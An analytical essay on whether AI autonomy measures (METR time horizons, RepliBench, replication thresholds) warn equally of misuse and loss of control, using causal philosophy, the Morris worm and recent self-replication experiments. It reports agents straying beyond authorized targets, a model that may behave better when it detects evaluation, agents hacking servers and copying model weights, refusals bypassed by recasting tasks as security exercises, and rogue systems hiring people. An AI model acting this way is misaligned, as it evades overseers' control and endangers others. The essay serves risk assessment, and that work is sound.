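# What AI autonomy warns of: misuse and loss of control compared

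## Signs of autonomy in AI systems and the two kinds of risk they are used to judge

AI systems that run on large language models can now act as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system plans, runs commands, reads the results and continues for hours without help. Evaluators measure how independently these systems can work, and AI companies and governments treat the results as early warnings of severe harm of two broad kinds. One is misuse, in which a person sets out to do damage with an AI system. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the system. It is an open question whether one measurement can warn equally well of both, and the answer affects how alarming a high score should be.

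In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours (a result discussed in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). That was double the figure for the leading model of two months before, according to Understanding AI. If the estimate is right, the jump could greatly affect one risk and hardly affect another, whether the risk is that someone makes a pathogen, that someone breaks into a hospital's network, or that Anthropic loses control of its own model. METR was mainly concerned with the last of these when, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it undertook to find better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control. Developers' own ratings already differ by risk within a single release. OpenAI gave two models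 of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, the same high ratings for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, TheZvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but only Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

### Who supplies the intention

Misuse is severe harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and it does not strictly require an AI system with aims of its own. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, list ordinary malfunction as a possible trigger alongside misalignment, in which a system's aims differ from those its makers intended.

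Loss of control has no settled definition. Stix and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found that they disagree on basic points. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows for recovery. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than people, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues instead propose degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* is a nuisance that people contain easily. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The degrees matter for interpreting a test, because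 a result may be good evidence about the risk of an agent that takes a company weeks to clear out of its network but poor evidence about the risk of extinction.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A thief might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and direct it to do something destructive. METR counted this case among the autonomy risks in an early example protocol for testing models, and noted that the system need not escape or form harmful goals by itself. The theft and the instructions make this misuse, and it is also loss of control if the thief then cannot stop the system. The same protocol lists dangers that its tests would miss. One is a model that gives advice good enough to let many more people create an engineered pandemic, which is misuse that involves hardly any autonomy.

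Neither kind of harm follows from ability alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses means, motive and opportunity to assess whether agents inside four AI companies could have started running without permission. Means are abilities, and motive corresponds to propensity, a system's tendency to act in a certain way. Opportunity depends on what tools and permissions people have given the system and who is watching it. The same model has less opportunity to cause harm on a sealed test machine than in an office where it holds the password to the company's cloud account.

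Ability and propensity can move in opposite directions. After its own test agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it strays past its authorized target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. The zero may understate GPT-6 Astra's propensity, since TheZvi describes the model as highly aware of when it is under evaluation, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Even so, autonomy scores could not have shown the fall from 48%, because they measure ability, such as how long a task a model can finish.

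### Three indicators that can come apart

An agentic indicator is a measured sign of how well an AI system acts on its own. General autonomy is the ability to plan, act, and notice and recover from errors across many kinds of task without human help. Self-sustaining operation is an AI system's ability to obtain the money, computing power and upkeep it needs to keep running. The task horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

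Signs of autonomy are distinct, though people often confuse them with each other and an agent that does well on one tends to do better on the others. An agent that can finish a two-day coding task may still be unable to keep itself running. To pay for its own servers, it needs a payment method that a hosting company will accept, possibly identity documents, and a monthly income. If the company suspends the account, the agent has to find another host before its current machine is shut down. Programming skill helps with only some of this. Conversely, computer worms have survived for years without any ability to plan, by taking the computing power they need from the machines they infect.

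A long task horizon does not guarantee general autonomy either. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents in the first half of 2026 could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. The same agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

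General autonomy has no agreed unit, and an attempt to measure it in METR's early protocol shows how much a single score can leave out. METR sorted tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person, each level four times as long as the one below, from a few minutes up to 64 to 256 hours. An agent's success rates on the levels add up to a total L, which converts into a horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. METR calculated this score for some hypothetical agents. One succeeds on 70% of day-long tasks but on no week-long or month-long ones, and scores 8.2 hours. Another is less reliable on short tasks but succeeds on 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones, and scores 2.8 hours. The agent with the lower score is the more worrying one on METR's sample month-long task, which is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet.

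### How METR fits a task horizon

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers proposed the task horizon now in use as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

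METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* the agent's chance of completing it, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, makes a convenient example. Its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, the figure that Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, discusses, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 16 / 4 is also 4, so β is about 1. The same curve then puts the 95% horizon at 16 / 19 of an hour, or some 50 minutes. METR does not publish that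 last figure, and nobody should lean on the tail of a fitted curve, but the arithmetic gives an idea of how fast the horizon shrinks when a task leaves no room for failure.

METR corrects two common misreadings of time horizons on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 12 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes it harder to estimate danger from a time horizon. A threat pathway, meaning one specified route from an AI system's abilities to severe harm, consists of particular tasks, and the average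 over a test suite does not show whether those tasks are among the ones the agent always gets right.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Ziegler and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at around 50 minutes, and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. A little over a year later, Mythos Preview's horizon was nearly twenty times as long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. For the strongest models available in November 2026, Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Todd extrapolated it from Anthropic's index of general capability, so it projects the old trend and is not based on testing the models on long tasks.

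### Testing replication step by step

The most demanding version of self-sustaining operation is autonomous replication, in which a system also funds, installs and maintains copies of itself. Evaluators break this ability into steps that they can test separately in a closed environment, because they don't want to release a model with a bank account to see whether it can keep itself running. METR's protocol mentions legal and ethical limits among the obstacles to realistic tests.

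The best-known test of this sort is *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these parts and tested five leading models on them. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and hosting companies require, and to set up a lasting installation. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when given only the hardest variants.

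Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the model with the 50-minute horizon. It could not reliably finish an hour's programming, yet it could already manage most of the separate pieces of replication, and what stopped it was partly identity checks. Longer horizons since then have probably helped with upkeep, which is largely debugging, but it is much less clear that they help a model pass a check that requires a passport.

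Stepwise results can overstate or understate a system's chance of replicating itself. A system that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing all ten, if failures are independent. Counting a step as passed after one success in ten attempts also overstates the chance, because outside the laboratory a failed attempt may close an account or alert a defender. The results can understate it because an agent can sometimes go back and try another route, and a human accomplice can supply the one step it lacks. The list of steps is also a guess about how replication would go. A system that fails the identity check could still replicate if it found a way around the check, for instance by running on stolen machines.

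### What the scores leave out

METR's horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them right or wrong. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about AI's wider effects. That goes too far, given how consistently the trend has held, but the limitations he quotes from METR's own paper are real. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The tasks therefore leave out much of what a system would face in sustaining itself while people tried to shut it down, including opponents, limited resources and mistakes it could not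 undo.

How well the scores apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies and finds 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors are new to each task, while an expert who knows the code might take a tenth of the time. An hour on METR's scale can therefore be six minutes on a company's, but adjusting for this still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. Hong (2026) similarly reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own capability index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. According to Newsroom America, when METR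 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Judging whether a model has crossed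 a fixed danger threshold requires the horizon itself, which is less certain than the trend. The trend is better evidence of how soon the next model might cross that threshold.

Tests can also saturate, meaning that the best systems pass nearly everything in them. Understanding AI cites MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so close together that the differences may be noise. A horizon can saturate too, because METR needs failed tasks to locate it. If an agent fails hardly any, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies at or beyond the edge of the data. METR anticipated this and enlarged its suite in January 2026 to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimates for the others. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report*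 (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from this suite and has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap that would take over a year to cover at one doubling every four months. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction alone lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but hardly changed those of older ones. Since May, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

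Marcus objects that a test suite too easy to distinguish models at 50% success can still distinguish them at 80%, and has even more room to do so at 95%. He is right about 80%, where METR publishes a figure and the trend looks much the same. At higher rates, however, broken tasks limit what can be measured. If two tasks in a hundred are broken, no model can show a 99% horizon, however good it is. Longer tasks are a more direct remedy, and METR added some, along with more open-ended ones, in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Until tests improve, a new model can be much more capable than its predecessor and still get a score that is indistinguishable from it.

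## How a skill can bear on a threat, and what its presence or absence then shows

The danger a new model poses depends partly on what role autonomy plays in a given threat, so even a perfect measurement of autonomy would not be enough to judge it. Autonomy may be part of what the threat is, necessary for it, helpful but not necessary, or merely common in the same models as the danger without contributing to it. Passing or failing an autonomy test means something different in each case. Philosophers of science have studied these distinctions for decades, mostly using house fires and nervous systems as examples, and much of their work applies to AI.

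### Causes, conditions and parts

Investigators often blame a house fire on a short circuit. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, pointed out that they cannot mean the fire needed a short circuit, because an overturned oil stove would have done as well. Nor can they mean that a short circuit was enough. Without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot, the house would not have burned. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable member of a set of conditions that together were enough, and that no other such set was present that night. Mackie's name for this is an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of a set that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. In symbols, the fire occurs exactly when

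(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y stands for all the other sets that would also have been enough. Neither A nor X is enough alone.

A skill is a contributory cause of a threat when it opens one of several realistic routes to it. For example, an AI agent that can probe a hospital's network all night contributes to a break-in, though a patient team of people could do the probing instead. Mackie also allowed for cases in which a factor belongs to every set of conditions sufficient for an outcome. A skill that meets this description is a necessary condition, because the threat cannot occur without it.

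After an agent carries out a break-in, investigators may rightly conclude that it would not have happened without the agent. Mackie calls such a factor necessary *post factum*, meaning that it belonged to every sufficient set present on that occasion. This does not show that break-ins of this kind need an agent, because attackers without one might hire people instead.

None of this covers a skill that is part of the threat itself. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie's later book requires a cause and its effect to be distinct events. Running the last lap does not cause someone to run the race, because the lap is part of the race. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, study this relation of part to whole, which they call constitutive relevance. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away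 when something touches its head. To show that a neuron is part of the backing away, biologists can disable it and find that a touched worm no longer reverses. They can also stimulate it and watch an untouched worm reverse, or touch the head and record the neuron firing. Craver and colleagues add that the neuron must fire in the same way, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments. Otherwise the biologists may have forced the neuron to do something it never does when a worm backs away.

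A mere correlate of something is neither a cause nor a part of it. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes an example from Craver's earlier work. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the tasks. Functional brain scanners rely on blood flow and are still useful. So measuring a skill that plays no part in a threat may still be useful, because a correlate can be a good indicator.

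### Removing the skill, and replacing it

Two questions are enough to classify most cases. The first is whether the threat would remain if the AI system lacked the skill and everything else stayed the same. The second is whether someone or something else could supply what the skill provided, and whether the result would still be the same threat.

Testing a skill's role only by removing it can mislead in both directions. People have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. Craver and colleagues observe that removing one may change nothing a doctor would notice, although both are parts of the process. Similarly, an AI system that can both rent servers and break into them still has computers to run on if it loses the ability to pay. The test should therefore remove the whole function, which here is obtaining computing power by any means.

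A removal test can also count too many things as parts of a process. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedals, and without it pedaling wouldn't move the bicycle. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the process that turns pedaling into motion. Baumgartner and Casini object that the same reasoning would admit gravity and road friction. AI similarly depends on electricity and working chips. Removing them would end every AI threat but reveal nothing about autonomy.

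Under the replacement test, anyone can supply a system's electricity and the threat stays the same. Self-sustaining operation is different, because autonomous replication by definition happens without human help. If a person pays the bills and restarts the copies that crash, the result is a person running many AI systems, not autonomous replication. That may be dangerous, but the person can change their mind, run out of money or be arrested. Self-sustaining operation is therefore constitutive of autonomous replication. The ability to copy weights out of a guarded data center is at most necessary, and only as long as nobody else does the job. A system needs its weights on an outside machine before it can run there, but a thief could put them there, and if the developer has published the weights, the step is already done.

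The replacement test has to compare harms, because otherwise its result depends on how someone has worded a definition. Anyone could define "agent-run extortion" as extortion that an AI agent conducts alone, which would make autonomy constitutive of a kind of misuse. But the victims are no better off if an extortionist does by hand what the agent would have done, so the narrow definition makes no distinction that matters to them. If a person has to keep an AI system's copies running, however, everyone else is better off than with copies that need nobody, because there is somebody to stop. How much better off varies, and the line between a part of a threat and a very useful help to it is not perfectly sharp.

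Baumgartner and Casini's own theory provides a further check. They hold that whatever changes a whole also changes at least one member of a minimal set of its parts. A firewall that stops a system from replicating must therefore do so by stopping the funding, installing, maintaining or adapting. But an extortion campaign can become worse because the extortionist takes on a skilled partner, while the agent's share of the work stays the same.

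Craver and colleagues' point about overlapping ranges applies to AI too. If a model can no longer replicate after losing all its autonomy, that shows some autonomy matters for replication. But increasing its task horizon from 4 hours to 12 may make no difference, because the change that matters may lie entirely below 4 hours or far above 12.

### The Morris worm

The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert Morris, is a counterexample to the claim that autonomy is part of replication. On the evening of 2 November 1988, it began to copy itself across the Internet, then a network of some 60,000 computers, and it reached thousands of them. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) calls it a worm, which he defines as a program that runs independently and can spread a fully working version of itself to other machines.

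The worm listed the machines that its current host could reach and tried to enter them through a debugging option in the mail program, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, or trusted logins between machines. It also guessed passwords, first trying variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. It needed no payments or operator, but it had no general autonomy because Morris had fixed every move in advance.

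The lack of autonomy made the worm easy to stop. On Sun computers, one of its attacks only crashed the program it targeted, because Morris had not included the code for that type of machine. Spafford reports that a programmer could have written that code in hours, but the worm could not. A group at Berkeley had stopgap measures ready less than 12 hours after the worm was discovered. Patching the mail program alone was not enough, and patched machines at Purdue University caught the worm again through another route. Staff at Purdue then found that they could block the infection without a patch by creating a directory named "sh" in the folder for temporary files. The worm tried to build itself under that name. Its code would switch to another name if it found a leftover file called "sh", but had no such provision for a directory.

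So replication itself does not require general autonomy, either as a part or as a condition. The Morris worm was good at copying itself, but it could not deal with obstacles its author had not foreseen, and it was bad at persisting once people started to work against it. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, makes a similar distinction, with separate scales for making a running copy and for persisting across different computing environments. The claim about autonomy therefore has to be about replication that adapts and sustains itself.

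An AI-driven worm comes much closer. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one and released it in a sealed test network, as described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It examines each machine, works out an attack for it, and revises the plan if the attack fails, so when defenders patch one flaw, it can look for another. It runs its language model on captured machines that have suitable chips, so no AI company can cut off its access to the model. It also exploited flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, by reading the published security notices.

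The worm's model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and earlier research had dismissed models of that size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues made up for the weakness with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. The harness split each attack into phases, kept track of what the worm had found and supplied technical details the model lacked. People therefore provided part of the skill, but they did so beforehand, and nobody stepped in while the worm was running. The replacement test needs refining to reflect this. Help that people build in before release does not reduce the threat, since nobody has to go on giving it. Only help that the system continues to need gives people some control over it. Tests should also cover the model and harness together rather than the model alone, because the autonomy belongs to the combination.

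Guan and colleagues' worm is adaptable at one kind of task, breaking into computers and installing itself there, whereas general autonomy covers many kinds. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) separates adaptation from planning more fully. In its experiments, small language models reproduced with variation, for instance by copying and mutating their own weights. Selection then improved them and fitted them to narrow niches, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug without planning. But selection also lowered the mutation rate, and a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may end its evolution. Replication by teaching a successor remains too expensive and technically difficult for large models. Selection also works by discarding failures, so it seems poorly suited to facing defenders who can respond in 12 hours.

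The parts of rogue replication, meaning autonomous replication that nobody has authorized, are therefore upkeep and adaptation to obstacles that the builders did not foresee. General autonomy is the broadest way to have both, but a narrower skill will do in a narrow enough environment. A task horizon is an imperfect measurement of some of the abilities involved, not one of the parts.

### From roles to evidence

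To say how much a test result should worry anyone, one has to state the worry as a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a given threat pathway is feasible with a given model: that a serious attempt, against the defenses that now exist, would have a realistic chance of success. It leaves open whether anyone, or the model itself, will make the attempt. Writing F for the hypothesis, Bayes' rule in its odds form is

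odds of F after the result = odds of F before × P(result | F) / P(result | not F)

where P(result | F) is the probability of the test result if the pathway is feasible. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, a ratio of 1/3 cuts them to a third, and a ratio of 1 means that the test was a waste of time.

I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the name "weight of evidence" to the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces the factor to Turing's work of 1941. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, each piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 to 1 then adds the same amount, whatever the starting point, and very small probabilities that differ by a large factor stay far apart on the scale. Turing's unit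 was the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the odds adds about 3 decibans, and Good thought that 1 deciban was about the smallest change a person could notice.

Mackie's formula shows how the role of a skill affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose a test detects skill A without error, and a pathway is feasible exactly when (A and X) or Y holds, where X is everything else the route through A requires and Y covers the routes that don't need A. A model that fails the test can then make the pathway feasible only through Y, so the share of failures among feasible cases measures how dispensable the skill is to the threat. If there is no Y, that share is zero and a failed test rules the pathway out. Models that pass when the pathway is infeasible have the skill but lack X. If X is rare, many harmless models pass, so a pass shows little, even if the skill is constitutive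 of the threat.

| Role of the skill | Models that fail although the pathway is feasible | What could change the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive part | Only those the test misjudges | Nothing, while the threat stays the same |
| Necessary condition | Only those the test misjudges | Someone finds a substitute for the skill |
| Contributory cause | All those that open the pathway by another route | Other routes open or close |
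| Mere correlate | As many as past cases suggest | Whatever linked the skill to the threat stops doing so |

A skill that is a constitutive part of a threat and one that is a necessary condition for it produce the same numbers on the day of the test, but those numbers differ in how long they stay reliable. If copying weights out of a data center is necessary for a pathway today, a model's failure on the test is reassuring until someone publishes the weights. A correlate may have a better likelihood ratio than a cause, but that ratio is based on past cases and can fall sharply when developers change how they train models.

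### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose evaluators give an autonomy test to 1,000 models, and 360 pass. Rogue replication is feasible with 100 of the models, and some kind of misuse is also feasible with 100, not necessarily the same ones. Autonomy is constitutive of rogue replication, so nearly all the models that make it feasible pass (99 of 100), and the test wrongly fails the other one. The remaining 261 passes come from the 900 models that don't make rogue replication feasible. Autonomy is contributory to misuse, and 63 of the 100 models that make misuse feasible pass, as do 297 of the other 900.

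Of the 360 models that pass, 99 make rogue replication feasible and 63 make the misuse feasible. An evaluator who knows only that a model has passed should therefore put the chance at 27.5% for rogue replication and 17.5% for misuse. Of the 640 models that fail, 1 makes rogue replication feasible and 37 make the misuse feasible.

| | Rogue replication | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if feasible | 0.99 | 0.63 |
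| Chance of a pass if not feasible | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 1/71 | 1/1.8 |
| Weight of a pass, in decibans | +5.3 | +2.8 |
| Weight of a fail, in decibans | −18.5 | −2.6 |
| Probability before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after a pass | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| Probability after a fail | 0.16% | 5.8% |

A pass is somewhat stronger evidence for rogue replication than for misuse, by 2.5 decibans. A fail is stronger evidence against rogue replication than against misuse, by about 16 decibans. It all but rules out rogue replication but leaves misuse more than half as likely as before. The threats therefore differ mostly in the test's rule-out value, meaning how strongly the absence of autonomy counts against each of them. The constitutive argument also implies that a high autonomy score is especially bad news about loss of control,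 but this is the smaller part of the difference.

The number of models that pass also limits how alarming a pass can be. Even if every model that made rogue replication feasible passed, they would be 100 of the 360 passes, or 27.8%, so the example is close to the maximum. If 900 of the 1,000 models passed, the maximum would be 11.1%, barely above the starting 10%. Mackie's discussion of influenza helps explain why. One might say that the virus causes influenza in people generally, but something else has to explain why only some people fall ill when the virus is present. Mackie calls the group within which a cause has to make a difference the causal field. When nearly all leading models are highly autonomous, autonomy is part of the field and no longer helps identify the dangerous ones. A fail would still be informative, but leading models hardly ever fail.

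How much a fail should reassure us depends almost entirely on how rarely the test misses a capable model. The example assumes that it misses one in a hundred. If it missed one in ten, with the same 360 passes overall, the chance that rogue replication is feasible after a fail would rise from 0.16% to 1.6%. If it missed one in three, the chance would be 5.2%, which is nearly the figure for misuse, so testing for a constitutive part would have almost no advantage.

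Misses on that scale are quite plausible. The small models that Guan and colleagues used had looked incapable until someone wrote a better harness. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told AI agents to break into a vulnerable server, find login details there, and set up a running copy of a language model on it. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs. It succeeded in 9, which is 7% of all runs but 19% of those in which it cooperated. GPT-5.4's success rate likewise rises from 15% to 33% when refusals are excluded. The higher figures matter for feasibility, because Air and colleagues could get around the Qwen models' refusals by presenting the task as a security exercise, and anyone with the weights can train refusals away.

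### How early the sign arrives

A reliable warning sign can still come too late. If autonomy is part of a threat and everything else the threat requires is already in place, the first model to pass the autonomy test is also the first to make the threat feasible, which leaves no time to prepare. If autonomy is instead a contributory skill, either the pass or the threat can come first. Agents may become autonomous years before anyone has the other things needed for a particular misuse, or the misuse may become feasible by another route while every model still fails the test.

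Early warning from a constitutive sign therefore has to come from its trend, and results from Air and colleagues suggest that a trend can leave little time. They ran the same test on three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which copied Qwen's weights because they cannot reach their own. Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of the runs that it did not refuse. The figure rose to 16% for Opus 4.5, from November, and 81% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. There was even less warning with OpenAI's models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs.

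In November 2025, the rates of complete success would not have alarmed many people. Opus 4 had succeeded in 2 runs of 36 and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37, a difference that could easily be luck. The separate steps looked very different:

| Share of runs reaching each step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights copied to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
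| Server software started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

By November, copying the weights had gone from rare to routine, and one step was holding the process back. Air and colleagues tested the older models in hindsight, but an evaluator who had run the test at the time would have had about three months' warning. Coarser measurements over a longer period gave more warning. Air and colleagues cite self-replication tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, with no case of a model attempting it unprompted.

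Even 81% does not mean that rogue replication is feasible. Each target had one easy flaw, no defenses, login details that an intruder could find, and the expensive chips that a copy needs. The agent also knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open Internet is probably the main obstacle. Progress on that obstacle is now worth tracking separately, because measuring a step that agents already complete 97% of the time can give no further warning.

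Task horizons allow longer forecasts, though rough ones. Suppose a pathway requires a horizon of 64 hours and the best model has a horizon of 16. If horizons double every four months, a model will reach the threshold in eight months. But an error in the horizon by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered, would shift that date by nearly five months in either direction. The threshold could then be anywhere from three months away, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, to thirteen months away.

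## Autonomy as part of what loss of control is

Autonomy is clearly part of rogue replication, and many researchers tie it to loss of control in general. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the field widely regards growing agency as an important sign of whether AI will get out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control. That claim is too broad, but a narrower version holds up well.

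The narrower argument goes like this. In rogue replication, no person makes the system's plans, pays for its servers, maintains its copies or restarts them after a crash, so the system has to see to all of this itself. Doing so for months is what general autonomy, self-sustaining operation and the task horizon are supposed to indicate. A system that clearly lacks these abilities therefore can't replicate on its own. A system that has them could, but it may have no tendency to try, or no opportunity. In symbols,

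P(rogue replication) = P(able) × P(opportunity | able) × P(attempt | able and has an opportunity)

where "able" means that a serious attempt would succeed. If the first factor is zero, the product is zero. If the first factor is one, the product can still be almost anything.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, explains that replication gets so much attention because it would let AI systems operate entirely outside human control and oversight, whereas other dangerous abilities make existing risks worse. Switching off a developer's servers would no longer help, and there would be "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues put it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts self-replication among the prerequisites for evading human control.

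### The replication threshold

In 2023, a researcher at the group that later became METR sketched a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The system starts in a data center that nobody monitors, with internet access, some money, and a copy of its own weights and software. To meet the threshold, it must earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and deal with bugs. It must also cope with ordinary changes, such as a website closing or a competitor ruining its line of business, and be plausibly resilient to people who try to shut it down.

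No laboratory can check all of that directly, so the sketch makes cautious assumptions. For example, if a system can go from one copy to a few, evaluators assume it can go on to many. The sketch also proposes two lists of tasks that are easier to score.

The "necessary" tasks are ones that almost any replicating system should manage. They include opening an email account and a cloud account, finding the addresses of two people who recently joined a company, installing a small language model on a rented server, and fixing a minor bug in a web-browsing tool. They don't test whether the system can earn money or adapt to serious obstacles, so a model that passes them all may still be far from replicating. The harder "borderline" tasks include a freelance job, worth about $2,000, to build a website that takes bookings and payments, and efficiently running a model too large for one chip across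 eight chips. A system could fail any one of these and still find another way to replicate, but success on even a few would justify a closer investigation.

So, as the argument predicts, failure on the easy list is strong evidence against replication, while success on the hard list is only moderate evidence for it. But this depends on the author having correctly guessed what every route requires. Guan and colleagues' worm, for example, needs neither a cloud account nor an income because it takes its computing power from the machines it captures. The threshold also assumes that the agent already has its own weights and that nobody is watching, though reaching that position is the hardest step for many systems. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't show whether a model would get into that position or want to.

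### Hired, deceived and willing people

A rogue system might get people to do tasks it cannot do itself. The 2023 sketch includes a task in which the agent directs a graphic designer, and it notes that a system good enough at hiring contractors could achieve almost any goal that way.

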